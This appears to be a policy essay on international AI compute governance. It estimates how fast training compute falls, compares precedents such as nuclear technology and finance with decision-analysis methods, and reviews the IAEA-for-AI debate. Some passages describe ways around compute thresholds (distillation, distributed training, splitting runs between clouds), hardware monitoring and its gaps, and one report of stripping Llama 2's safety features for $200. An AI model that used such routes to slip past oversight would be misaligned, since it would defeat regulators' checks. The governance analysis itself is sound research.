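If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, another developer could match it three years later with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations at g = 3, or 4.6 × 10²³ at g = 6.

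The table below converts these numbers into the chips and electricity an inspector would look for. It assumes a 90-day training run on H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drawing about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. The last column shows how long the requirement takes to fall to 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

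| g | Operations needed after three years | Chips | Power | Months to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 41 MW | never |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.5 MW | 25 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 190 kW | 15 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 32 | 41 kW | 12 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 | 10 kW | 10 |

A 41-megawatt data centre is hard to hide, but a 1.5-megawatt one looks like many others, and eight chips fit in a single server. A real project would need more than these amounts because developers also run experiments that fail, but that extra is much smaller than the differences between the rows.

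Nobody knows g precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a value of about 3, which means a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the prices of open models.

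Some newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models by estimated capability and measures how much less compute the later models in each group used. The reductions range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts g between 16 and 60. The usual figure is 3. Part of the gap arises because the usual figure covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first, largest stage of training, while MIRI's estimate covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages, when developers refine a model. MIRI also draws its trend line through the models that used compute most efficiently. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the best followers can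 do, but it will overstate what a typical one can. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one participant gave several reasons for thinking the estimate too high.

Rates that high can't continue for long, and two years of data can't support projecting them three years ahead. At g = 60, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained three years later on one H100 in about two weeks.

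Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. If so, g would be lower for a follower without good data. A range of 3 to 10 seems sensible for scoring, and even the low end erodes the chokepoint within a few years.

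### Cheaper chips and ways around a threshold

Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year as the year before. Combined with g = 3, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a $100 million training run would cost about $1.7 million three years later.

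*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples that fit this rate quite well. The cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. In 2022, Mosaic claimed that it could match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

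Developers can also avoid a limit on training compute without waiting for progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several methods, including distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A company could train a large model above a legal threshold, never release it, and sell a distilled model that falls below the threshold.

Another method is to use more computing during inference, when a model answers a question, which can improve its performance without extra training. This makes a threshold based on training compute less effective, but it does not necessarily weaken the chokepoint, because anyone who wants millions of such answers still needs a lot of chips.

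Distributed training spreads one training run over many sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which makes a training run harder to recognise from network traffic. A developer could also split a run between cloud companies. For example, the 2022 language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could be divided into 58 pieces of 10²² operations, each of which would fall below any reporting threshold set above that size.

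Distributed training is the most serious of these threats to the frontier score because it could remove the need for large, visible data centres. But it isn't clear that distributed training can keep up with the frontier. A 10-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and companies keep building larger sites, which suggests that putting the chips together still has big advantages.

### When a developer publishes the weights

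Publishing a model's weights makes the formula irrelevant for that model, since nobody else has to train it. The important number is then the lag between the first model with a capability and the first openly released model with the same capability.

This lag has varied a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 roughly matched the original GPT-4 on common benchmarks in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 appeared. Gomes notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 that its open model R1 rivalled leading proprietary systems. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, only about four months earlier. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and a developer's own benchmark results may overstate its model's performance.

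Four months of ordinary progress at g = 3 reduces the compute needed for training by about 30%, whereas people who use a published model need no training compute. They can also run compressed versions of many open models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor their use.

Changing a published model is cheap too. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200. A control on large clusters would not affect a project that small.

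### Two effects and two scores

Pilz and colleagues explain that falling compute requirements do more than erode the compute chokepoint. They describe an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had described the same two effects for training data.

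In their model, performance depends on how many operations an investment buys and on how well the algorithms use those operations:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the algorithms. Both improve over time, so every investor's performance rises.

To illustrate the access effect with invented numbers, suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls fourfold each year. A company that spends $500 million on training reaches the capability in six months. One that spends $5 million takes just under four years, and a hobbyist with $5,000 takes almost nine. But by then the first company has had more than eight years of further progress and can do things the hobbyist can't.

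The gap is even larger because the leaders keep using more compute. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled every year. If that continued for three years from 10²⁶ operations, the largest run would take 6.4 × 10²⁷. Matching today's model by then would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ at g = 3, about 1,700 times less.

AI therefore needs two scores for its physical chokepoint, one for the frontier and one for any fixed level of capability. The frontier score can stay high, or even rise, while the other falls. An official who wants to slow a race between the leading developers should use the frontier score. The fixed-capability score is the right one for keeping terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon, because a model that can provide that help can still do so after better models appear.

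Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors, which gives governments and companies a chance to prepare before others catch up. For example, a leading developer could use its model to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Such preparation works less well where attack is easier than defence, as may be true in biotechnology.

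The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains very little, and small developers can catch up completely.

Some capabilities may never pass through the chokepoint because they take too little computation to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. The American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequence data that was a thousand times lower than the general one. Lower thresholds help, but they cover many more developers, whom inspectors can't find by looking for very large data centers.

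### What an inspector could check

A chokepoint is useful to a treaty only if outsiders can check what happens there. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that such checks were achievable for large-scale AI training if governments prepared for them.

Baker based this on the record of nuclear verification under non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits, and nuclear test bans, which an international network of 300 sensor stations helps to monitor. The strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, although several weaker predecessors have. He then considered likely objections to AI verification, such as the cost and the risk of exposing secrets, and argued that states had accepted similar burdens in the nuclear case. For example, the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons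 were based, which is surely more sensitive information than the location of a data centre.

The nuclear record is encouraging, but only a few known attempts at serious cheating tested the strongest systems, and nobody can count violations that went undiscovered. Baker's conclusion also assumed that engineers would develop affordable ways to check chips without revealing the owner's secrets, and that governments would set up a limited inspection system they could expand quickly later.

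Three years later, the first of these was still mostly unfinished. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms for governing AI, from those ready to use to those that exist only as ideas. He based the ratings on published research and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table lists some of the main mechanisms by the question each would answer.

| Question | Method | State in April 2026 |
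|---|---|---|
| Where are the large data centres? | Power use and heat seen from above | Usable now, but can't show what the computers are doing |
| How many chips does a site have? | Physical inspection | Usable now, with permission to enter |
| Are the chips training a model? | Software that classifies activity from power and network data | 95% accurate with cooperative operators |
| Where is a particular chip? | Timing its replies to servers in known places | Near-term |
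| How much computing has a chip done? | Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research and has no working prototype |
| Did the developer train the model as declared? | Cryptographic records of the training | Needs research |
| Have all the required governments approved a run? | Chips that need several digital signatures to start | Speculative |

Even at 95% accuracy, most of the jobs the software flags could be false alarms if training runs are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs are training runs, and the software is wrong 5% of the time for both training runs and other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs. Researchers also haven't tested it systematically against operators who try to disguise their work.

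Some components for better checks already exist. The H100 has counters that record its operations and a protected area that can prove which software is running. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and a determined owner could probably interfere with them. Ansari also reports that the protected area can't yet cover a job that runs on several chips at once, so it can't verify a frontier training run, which may use thousands.

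Several proposals assume that engineers will solve these problems. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Pause Button" that could stop dangerous training runs worldwide, partly through chips that shut down after a set number of operations. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms that require hardware changes aren't ready.

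Chips with secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year (g = 3), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would by then need at most 2.4 × 10²³, or fewer than 80 H100s running for 90 days. Meters could therefore arrive in time to monitor the frontier models of the 2030s, but too late to contain the capabilities of today's models.

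Ansari argues that meters should make cheating more expensive than complying for companies, and leave evidence when a government tampers with its own chips. They wouldn't have to be impossible to defeat. The nuclear standard is similar, since inspectors' seals can't stop a state from opening a container but do show that someone has. Governments would be less likely to accept a remote off-switch, because few would want another country to be able to disable their computers.

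For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. The EU applies its compute threshold using developers' own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

### AI's scores at three dates

The scores below are illustrative and use the same scale, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), as the earlier scores for nuclear technology. "Older capability" means what the best models could do three years before the date at the top of the column. Verifiability at the frontier has one row for checks made without a state's permission and another for checks made with it.

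| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint, frontier | 2 (few suppliers, but a few chips were enough for important work) | 4 (tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American export controls) | 4 (much larger clusters, but also smuggling) |
| Physical chokepoint, older capability | 1 (ordinary graphics chips) | 2 (matching GPT-3 cost hundreds of thousands of dollars) | 1 (comparable models are free to download) |
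| Verifiability from outside, frontier | 1 (almost nothing to see) | 2 (large data centres) | 2 (larger data centres, but no view of what they are doing) |
| Verifiability with access, frontier | 2 (company records) | 3 (inspectors could count chips) | 3 (better tests of activity, but no secure meters) |
| Verifiability, older capability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AI's chokepoint score is now 4 for frontier capabilities, the same as nuclear technology's, but only 1 for older capabilities. An average of 2.5 would not describe either accurately.

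The frontier's chokepoint score of 4 in 2026 is the least certain entry. It depends on leading models still needing huge clusters and on only a few companies making the chips. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. If China built a complete supply chain, the score would probably fall to 3, because a treaty would then need China's cooperation to control the supply of chips. If developers could train frontier models across many small sites, the score might fall to 2, and inspectors would no longer have the large buildings to inspect that both frontier verifiability scores depend on.

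## A worked matrix of six precedents and six dimensions

The matrix below rates AI and the six usual precedents from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are invented for illustration. They use the same scales as the earlier dated scores for nuclear technology and AI, though a few scores differ by a point. A high score for harm means the harm could be both sudden and very large. The number in brackets is the gap between a precedent's score and AI's.

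| | Verifiability | Physical chokepoint | State control | Pace of change | Diffusion | Harm | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Finance | 3 (0) | 3 (2) | 1 (0) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 3 (2) | 6 |
| Biotechnology | 2 (1) | 2 (3) | 2 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 8 |
| Nuclear technology | 4 (1) | 5 (0) | 5 (4) | 2 (3) | 1 (2) | 5 (0) | 10 |
| Aviation | 5 (2) | 4 (1) | 2 (1) | 2 (3) | 3 (0) | 2 (3) | 10 |
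| Internet | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 1 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 (2) | 1 (4) | 11 |
| Climate | 4 (1) | 2 (3) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 5 (2) | 2 (3) | 14 |

With equal weights, finance is the closest precedent, differing from AI by no more than two points on any dimension. Nuclear technology matches AI exactly on chokepoints and harm but differs by four points on state control and three on pace. The totals don't show whether a precedent is roughly similar to AI on every dimension or identical on some and very different on others.

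### Choosing the columns

If the matrix includes only verifiability, chokepoint and harm, nuclear technology is one point from AI, finance is four points away and the internet is nine. With only state control and pace, the internet matches AI exactly, finance is one point away and nuclear technology is the farthest at seven.

Both choices are easy to defend. Verifiability, chokepoints and harm affect whether a treaty would be enforceable and worthwhile, and state control and pace matter for whether governments can keep up with private firms. An advocate could also pick whichever set gives the answer they prefer, a suspicion that comes up in the dispute over an IAEA for AI.

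One check is to try every possible set of columns. Six dimensions give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 sets, from single columns to the full table.

| Closest precedent | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| Finance alone | 25 |
| Nuclear technology alone | 11 |
| Aviation alone | 3 |
| Internet alone | 2 |
| Biotechnology alone | 2 |
| Climate alone | 0 |
| Tie for first place | 20 |

Finance shares first place in 19 of the 20 ties, so it is first or joint first in 44 of the 63 sets. Biotechnology comes second in the full table but rarely wins, because finance is usually just ahead of it.

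The 11 sets of columns in which nuclear technology comes first alone all leave out state control. Two people who disagree about the nuclear precedent could therefore avoid a lot of argument by asking whether it matters that governments ran the bomb programmes while companies lead in AI. If it does, the state control column belongs in the comparison, and nuclear technology never comes first alone, whatever other columns they include.

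Counting every set equally gives too much weight to comparisons on only a few dimensions. Of the 22 sets with at least four dimensions, finance ranks first alone in 15 and ties for first in four. Nuclear technology ranks first in the other three. Finance stays in first place when any single dimension is dropped from the full table, although without state control it ties with nuclear technology at 6.

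Climate can't be the closest match to AI, whichever dimensions are included and however they are weighted, because finance is at least one point closer on every dimension. Decision analysts call this dominance. It is the firmest conclusion in the matrix, and it doesn't require defending any weights, but it does depend on the scores. If AI's chokepoint score fell to 2, climate would match it exactly on that dimension and finance would be a point away.

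### What a weight means

Let verifiability, chokepoint and harm each have a weight of w, while the other three dimensions have a weight of 1. The distances of the two leading contenders are then

nuclear = w(1 + 0 + 0) + 4 + 3 + 2 = w + 9

finance = w(0 + 2 + 2) + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4w + 2

Nuclear technology is closer when w + 9 < 4w + 2, or w > 7/3. The three dimensions would then have more than 70% of the total weight.

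The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into country rankings, explains that when weighted scores are added up, the weights are rates of exchange rather than measures of importance. A weight of 7/3 means that a one-point difference on chokepoints counts for as much as a difference of two and a third points on pace. People who call chokepoints "more important" may hesitate to agree to that rate.

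A criterion's weight should also depend on how much the options differ on it. A British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of buying a family car. Most people would call safety very important, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, because it can't help anyone choose between them. In swing weighting, the method the guide recommends, participants judge how much the difference between the best and worst option on each criterion matters. They give the most significant difference a weight of 100 and compare the others with it.

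In the matrix, the gaps on verifiability range from 0 to 2 and those on state control from 0 to 4, so equal weights per point let state control move the result twice as much. Swing weighting accounts for this difference in range. If a two-point gap on verifiability is as serious as a four-point gap on state control, each point of verifiability should count twice as much as each point of state control.

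Suppose the author judges the largest gap in each of the six columns equally serious. Dividing each gap by the largest in its column then gives totals of 1.9 for finance, 2.8 for biotechnology, 3.1 for aviation, 3.3 for nuclear technology, 4.0 for the internet and 4.5 for climate. Finance and biotechnology remain in first and second place, but aviation and nuclear technology are no longer tied.

Asking experts for the weights doesn't settle what the weights should be. The OECD tested several methods on the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and schooling. With equal weights, university enrolment counted for about 13% and South Korea came fifth. When experts compared the indicators in pairs, university enrolment counted for 25% and South Korea came second. The OECD's handbook also warns that experts asked to divide 100 points among indicators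 may weight them by how urgently they think action is needed rather than by importance.

In the British guide's own example, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5, but moderate changes to the weights put C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The example also seems to contain an error, because C's score on one criterion is 40 in an early table and 80 in the later ones. With 40, C would get only 75 after the reweighting and A would still win, so a single wrong score can matter more than the choice of weights.

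### Adding up or ruling out

Adding the scores lets a good match on one dimension make up for a bad match on another. The OECD illustrates the problem with two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four indicators. Both average 6, though living in them would be very different. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is a partial remedy. It gives the first country 2.1 and the second 6.

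Using a geometric mean here requires turning each gap into a similarity score, for example by subtracting it from 5. Finance then gets 3.9, biotechnology 3.6, aviation 3.1 and nuclear technology 2.9. Nuclear technology falls behind aviation because its four-point gap on state control sharply lowers its geometric mean.

Another rule is to compare precedents two at a time and count the dimensions on which each is closer to AI. Finance beats the other five. But nuclear technology now beats aviation, by three dimensions to two with one tie, because the size of the gaps doesn't count. So with the same scores and equal weights, nuclear technology and aviation can tie or rank in either order, depending on the rule.

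Under a veto, closeness on one dimension can't compensate for a gap on another. Suppose an official will consider only precedents within one point of AI on chokepoints. Nuclear technology and aviation pass, but finance doesn't. If the official requires the same closeness on harm, only nuclear technology remains, and adding state control leaves no precedents. A different veto, which excludes any precedent more than two points from AI on any dimension, leaves only finance.

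The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, suggests a compromise in which minimum standards first remove unacceptable options and the scores of the rest are then added up. This suits precedents quite well, as long as the matrix's author can explain the minimum. For example, a chokepoint is a reasonable requirement for an official who wants to copy the IAEA, but not for one who is only choosing which histories to read.

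The British government's guide on options appraisal allows the more careful versions of these methods for sorting a long list of policies, but not for choosing from the shortlist, where it requires a cost-benefit analysis. It also excludes simple scoring and weighting, for "lack of transparency and objectivity". Most precedent matrices would count as simple scoring and weighting.

### Counting the same thing twice

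Verifiability and chokepoints overlap, and their scores in the matrix have a correlation of 0.64 across the six precedents. Chokepoints and diffusion are much more strongly correlated, at −0.95, which makes sense because a technology that needs scarce materials usually spreads slowly.

An author might respond by halving the weights of chokepoint and diffusion, so that together they count as one dimension. Finance and biotechnology remain the top two, but the internet rises from fifth place to third, ahead of nuclear technology and aviation.

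A correlation alone isn't enough to justify this. In an OECD example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. They could be two measures of one thing or separate steps in adopting a technology, and you can't tell which from statistics. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* similarly advises keeping correlated criteria unless there is a clear causal link.

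Chokepoints and diffusion are probably causally linked, but a precedent's distance from AI depends on the gaps between its scores and AI's, and the gaps on these two dimensions hardly correlate (0.19). Nuclear technology, for example, matches AI on chokepoints but is two points away on diffusion. Merging the two columns would also hide that AI is an exception to the general pattern, because frontier AI needs scarce chips while older capabilities spread quickly.

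### Adding a seventh precedent

Under some scoring rules, adding a row can change the order of the existing ones. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed one such rule for elections in the 1780s. On each dimension, a precedent gets one point for every other precedent that is further from AI, and half a point for every tie. Nuclear technology gets 15.5 points in total and aviation gets 14.5.

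Adding chemical weapons, with invented scores of 3, 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5, raises nuclear technology to 17.5 points and aviation to 18, so aviation moves ahead even though nothing about either has changed. Chemical weapons happen to fall between nuclear technology and aviation on state control and diffusion, where aviation is closer to AI, so aviation gains extra points on those two dimensions.

The OECD gives a more extreme example, in which seven indicators rank four countries. Borda's rule puts them in the order a, b, c, d, with 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. If the analyst drops d, the order of the other three reverses to c, b, a.

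Adding up the gaps avoids this problem, because the author compares each precedent only with AI on a fixed scale from 1 to 5. The problem returns if the author rescales each column to its lowest and highest scores, as in the IAPS ranking of regulators. The problem matters for precedent matrices because nobody has a complete list of precedents. If leaving out chemical weapons can reverse the order of nuclear technology and aviation, the order partly reflects which histories the author knew.

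### Changing the scores

Finance's lead is more sensitive to small changes in AI's scores than to the loss of any one column. Finance and biotechnology tie at 7 if AI gets a 2 for verifiability instead of a 3, or a 2 for state control instead of a 1. With both changes, biotechnology takes the lead with 6 to finance's 8.

Both changes are plausible. The illustrative scores for frontier AI in 2026 included a 2 for what outsiders can verify without permission and a 3 for what they can verify with it. Governments also restrict exports of AI chips, which some raters would count as a degree of state control.

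Finance's 3 for a physical chokepoint is also generous, since a clearing house or payment network is not a scarce material. A stricter rater might give finance a 1, which would put it level with biotechnology at 8.

The case for the nuclear precedent depends heavily on AI's chokepoint score. If that score falls from 5 to 3, finance is the closest precedent even on verifiability, chokepoint and harm alone. Its distance from AI is then 2, compared with 3 for both nuclear technology and biotechnology.

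Rating AI capabilities that anyone can download, instead of frontier capabilities, produces a larger change. Suppose this kind of AI scores 1 for verifiability, 1 for chokepoint and 5 for diffusion, with the other scores unchanged. The internet is then the closest precedent at a distance of 5, followed by biotechnology at 6 and finance at 8. Nuclear technology is last at 18. An official worried about biological weapons would still have good reason to start with biotechnology instead of the internet, which is four points away from AI on harm.

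### Varying everything at once

Changing one thing at a time can miss the effect of combinations, such as the two one-point changes that put biotechnology first. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed testing a ranking's uncertain choices while building it. The usual technique is Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer makes each choice at random, records the ranking, and repeats this many times.

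The OECD tested the Technology Achievement Index by recalculating it with different methods. Each run used one way of putting the indicators on a common scale, one aggregation rule, one weighting method and the weights of one of 20 experts, and some runs left out an indicator. Across 23 countries, the average shift from the published ranking was almost three places. Countries near the top and bottom moved least. In its handbook, the OECD concludes that if these choices reflect real disagreement among experts, the index isn't a robust measure of technological achievement.

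Analysts can also work out which choice causes most of the variation. For each choice X and result Y, they calculate

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

S is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on X. For the average shift in rank, S was 0.25 for the aggregation rule, 0.15 for leaving out an indicator, 0.07 for the choice of expert and 0.04 for the weighting method. The method of putting indicators on one scale contributed almost nothing. These shares add up to about half, and the rest comes from combinations of choices. When the analysts fixed the rule as simple addition, the ranking became much more stable. It may therefore be better to agree on a rule before debating weights.

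For the six precedents, random weights are simple enough to analyse without a computer. The table gives the exact probability that finance is closer to AI than each rival, assuming that every set of six weights adding up to 100% is equally likely.

| Rival | Probability that finance is closer |
|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 64/81 (79%) |
| Biotechnology | 7/8 (88%) |
| Aviation | 49/54 (91%) |
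| Internet | 35/36 (97%) |
| Climate | 1 (100%) |

Finance beats nuclear technology 79% of the time, so its chance of coming first overall is at most 79%. That chance is at least 54%, even if no two rivals ever beat it under the same weighting. This is a fairly solid lead, but it depends on assuming that the scores are correct and that every weighting is equally reasonable, including one that almost ignores harm. Few people would accept the second assumption.

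### Goodman and the ugly duckling

None of these tests can show that the six dimensions were the right ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought the problem was the idea of similarity itself. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he argued that calling two things similar tells us very little until we know in what respect, and that once we know, the word "similar" adds hardly anything.

Goodman's example is luggage at an airport. An onlooker may group the bags by shape, size or colour. The pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going. These people would disagree about which bags are alike, and none of them would be mistaken. Similarly, a treaty negotiator and a company's lawyer could reasonably disagree about which precedent AI resembles.

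Counting every feature two things share doesn't solve this problem, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, the ugly duckling is as similar to any other duckling as two ordinary ducklings are to each other.

The proof treats a feature as the list of things that have it, and counts every possible list. The matrix compares seven things, AI and the six precedents. A feature that AI shares with nuclear technology must have both on its list. Each of the other five things may be on the list or off it, which gives 2⁵ = 32 shared features. The same count holds for every other pair. With n things, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² features.

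Most of these features are silly. One of them belongs to AI, climate and aviation and to nothing else in the matrix, and no one would base a policy on it. But to discard the silly features, an author needs some standard other than similarity, such as evidence that a feature affects whether governance works. The research on environmental treaties at least tried to supply such evidence.

Some comparisons are still better than others, despite the theorem. Goodman's pilot has good reason to compare bags by weight, because an overloaded aircraft may crash. An author who says that inspections require something to inspect gives the same kind of reason. An author who says that "AI is most like finance" also needs to explain the purpose of the comparison.

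### Policies that hold up across scenarios

An official could look for policies that work tolerably well however AI develops, instead of deciding which precedent it resembles. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. Nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely each future is.

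A small version might use three futures for AI. In the concentrated future, dangerous models keep needing huge data centres. In the diffuse one, anyone can run them. In the mild one, AI never causes severe harm. The invented scores in the table show how well each policy does, out of 10.

| Policy | Concentrated | Diffuse | Mild | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect data centres | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
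| Strengthen defences against attacks | 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Light-touch regulation | 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Require incident reports and train reserve inspectors | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a given future and the best score available in that future. Inspecting data centres has a regret of 0 in the concentrated future and 6 in each of the other two. Requiring incident reports and training reserve inspectors isn't the best policy in any of the three, but its regret never exceeds 3. An official who can't tell which future is coming has good reason to choose the combined policy.

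An official who is fairly confident that the concentrated future will happen should not choose the cautious policy. If the diffuse and mild futures are equally likely, inspecting data centres has a higher expected score than the cautious policy once the probability of the concentrated future exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The disagreement is then about a question that evidence can help answer, such as how fast training costs fall.

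The method has its own version of the column problem, because someone has to choose the futures and score the policies. A policy can look robust because the analyst left out the future in which it fails. Regret also depends on which policies are in the table, so adding one can reverse the order of two others, much as adding chemical weapons did under Borda's rule. But the method doesn't require the analyst to pretend that AI has one fixed profile, which caused most of the trouble with the matrix.

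Precedents are still useful here because they can suggest futures and policies that analysts would not have thought of. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that tried this in June 2024. Its 12 participants, who included business leaders and two former members of Congress, read about two desirable worlds in 2045 and worked backwards to how people might have reached them. They also studied nineteenth- and early twentieth-century cases of machines replacing workers, electricity and economic growth, and monopolies. One aim was to find near-term policies compatible with many visions of a good outcome.

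That is a weaker test than robust decision-making, because AI had turned out well in both worlds, and a policy that suits both may be useless in a disaster. Lempert and colleagues think the history made the discussion more imaginative and more realistic, but no group did the exercise without it. They recommend designing future workshops to measure the difference.

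## The dispute over an IAEA for AI: how chosen dimensions decide the answer

In the invented matrix, nuclear technology ranked first without a tie only when the columns left out state control. People who argue about an IAEA for AI seldom draw up a matrix, but they also choose which dimensions to compare, and that choice largely determines their answer.

### The case for an agency

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposes "something like an IAEA" for projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies could deploy a model. The three cite nuclear energy and synthetic biology as examples of technologies too dangerous to regulate only after something goes wrong.

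They wanted no licences or audits for AI systems below the threshold. They thought the systems of 2023 were about as risky as other internet technologies, so they were already using two precedents, internet technologies for systems below the threshold and the IAEA for those above it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more guarded. Horowitz and Kahn describe an interviewer asking him whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. He didn't endorse the comparison, but he called for an international institution and cited the IAEA as an example.

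Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a more detailed case. He considers only frontier AI, because training it takes expensive equipment that outsiders can see. He thought that by 2030 the largest training run could be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and draw five gigawatts. Few companies could afford this, so an agency would need to watch only five to ten of them. Countries would have to accept its safeguards to import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. The agency would also share AI's benefits, as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology. It could start small, as the IAEA did when its first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors.

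Belfield also acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for huge data centres.

### The case against

In their best argument, Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which gives some countries nuclear materials for energy and denies them to others that want weapons. A cartel needs to control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They accept that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, but they expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and point to smuggling in the meantime. They think export controls can delay the spread of the technology but can't stop it.

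They add that chips may not matter much for many uses. If openly released models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and there is no small group of companies to regulate.

Their other main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. They note that more physics PhDs would also make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as if they were weapons. They would rather improve existing institutions, and they suggest the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as models.

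Private development isn't one of Horowitz and Kahn's three main objections, but other critics stress it. Minval Politika's Russian-language version of a *Foreign Affairs* article contrasts nuclear weapons, which states built and still control, with AI, which companies develop faster than states can regulate it. It adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also finds traditional arms control a poor fit. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, but this separation would need the kind of control that Horowitz and Kahn think AI doesn't allow.

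### The case for openness

Advocates of openness worry about who would hold power under a strict regime. Mozilla's 2023 statement, which doesn't mention the IAEA, warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition. It says that people can abuse open models, but that the same is true of proprietary ones.

Gomes supports this concern with figures on computing power. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics chips that AI needs. Most other countries can't train leading models, so downloading one is one of the few ways they can run AI without depending on a foreign provider.

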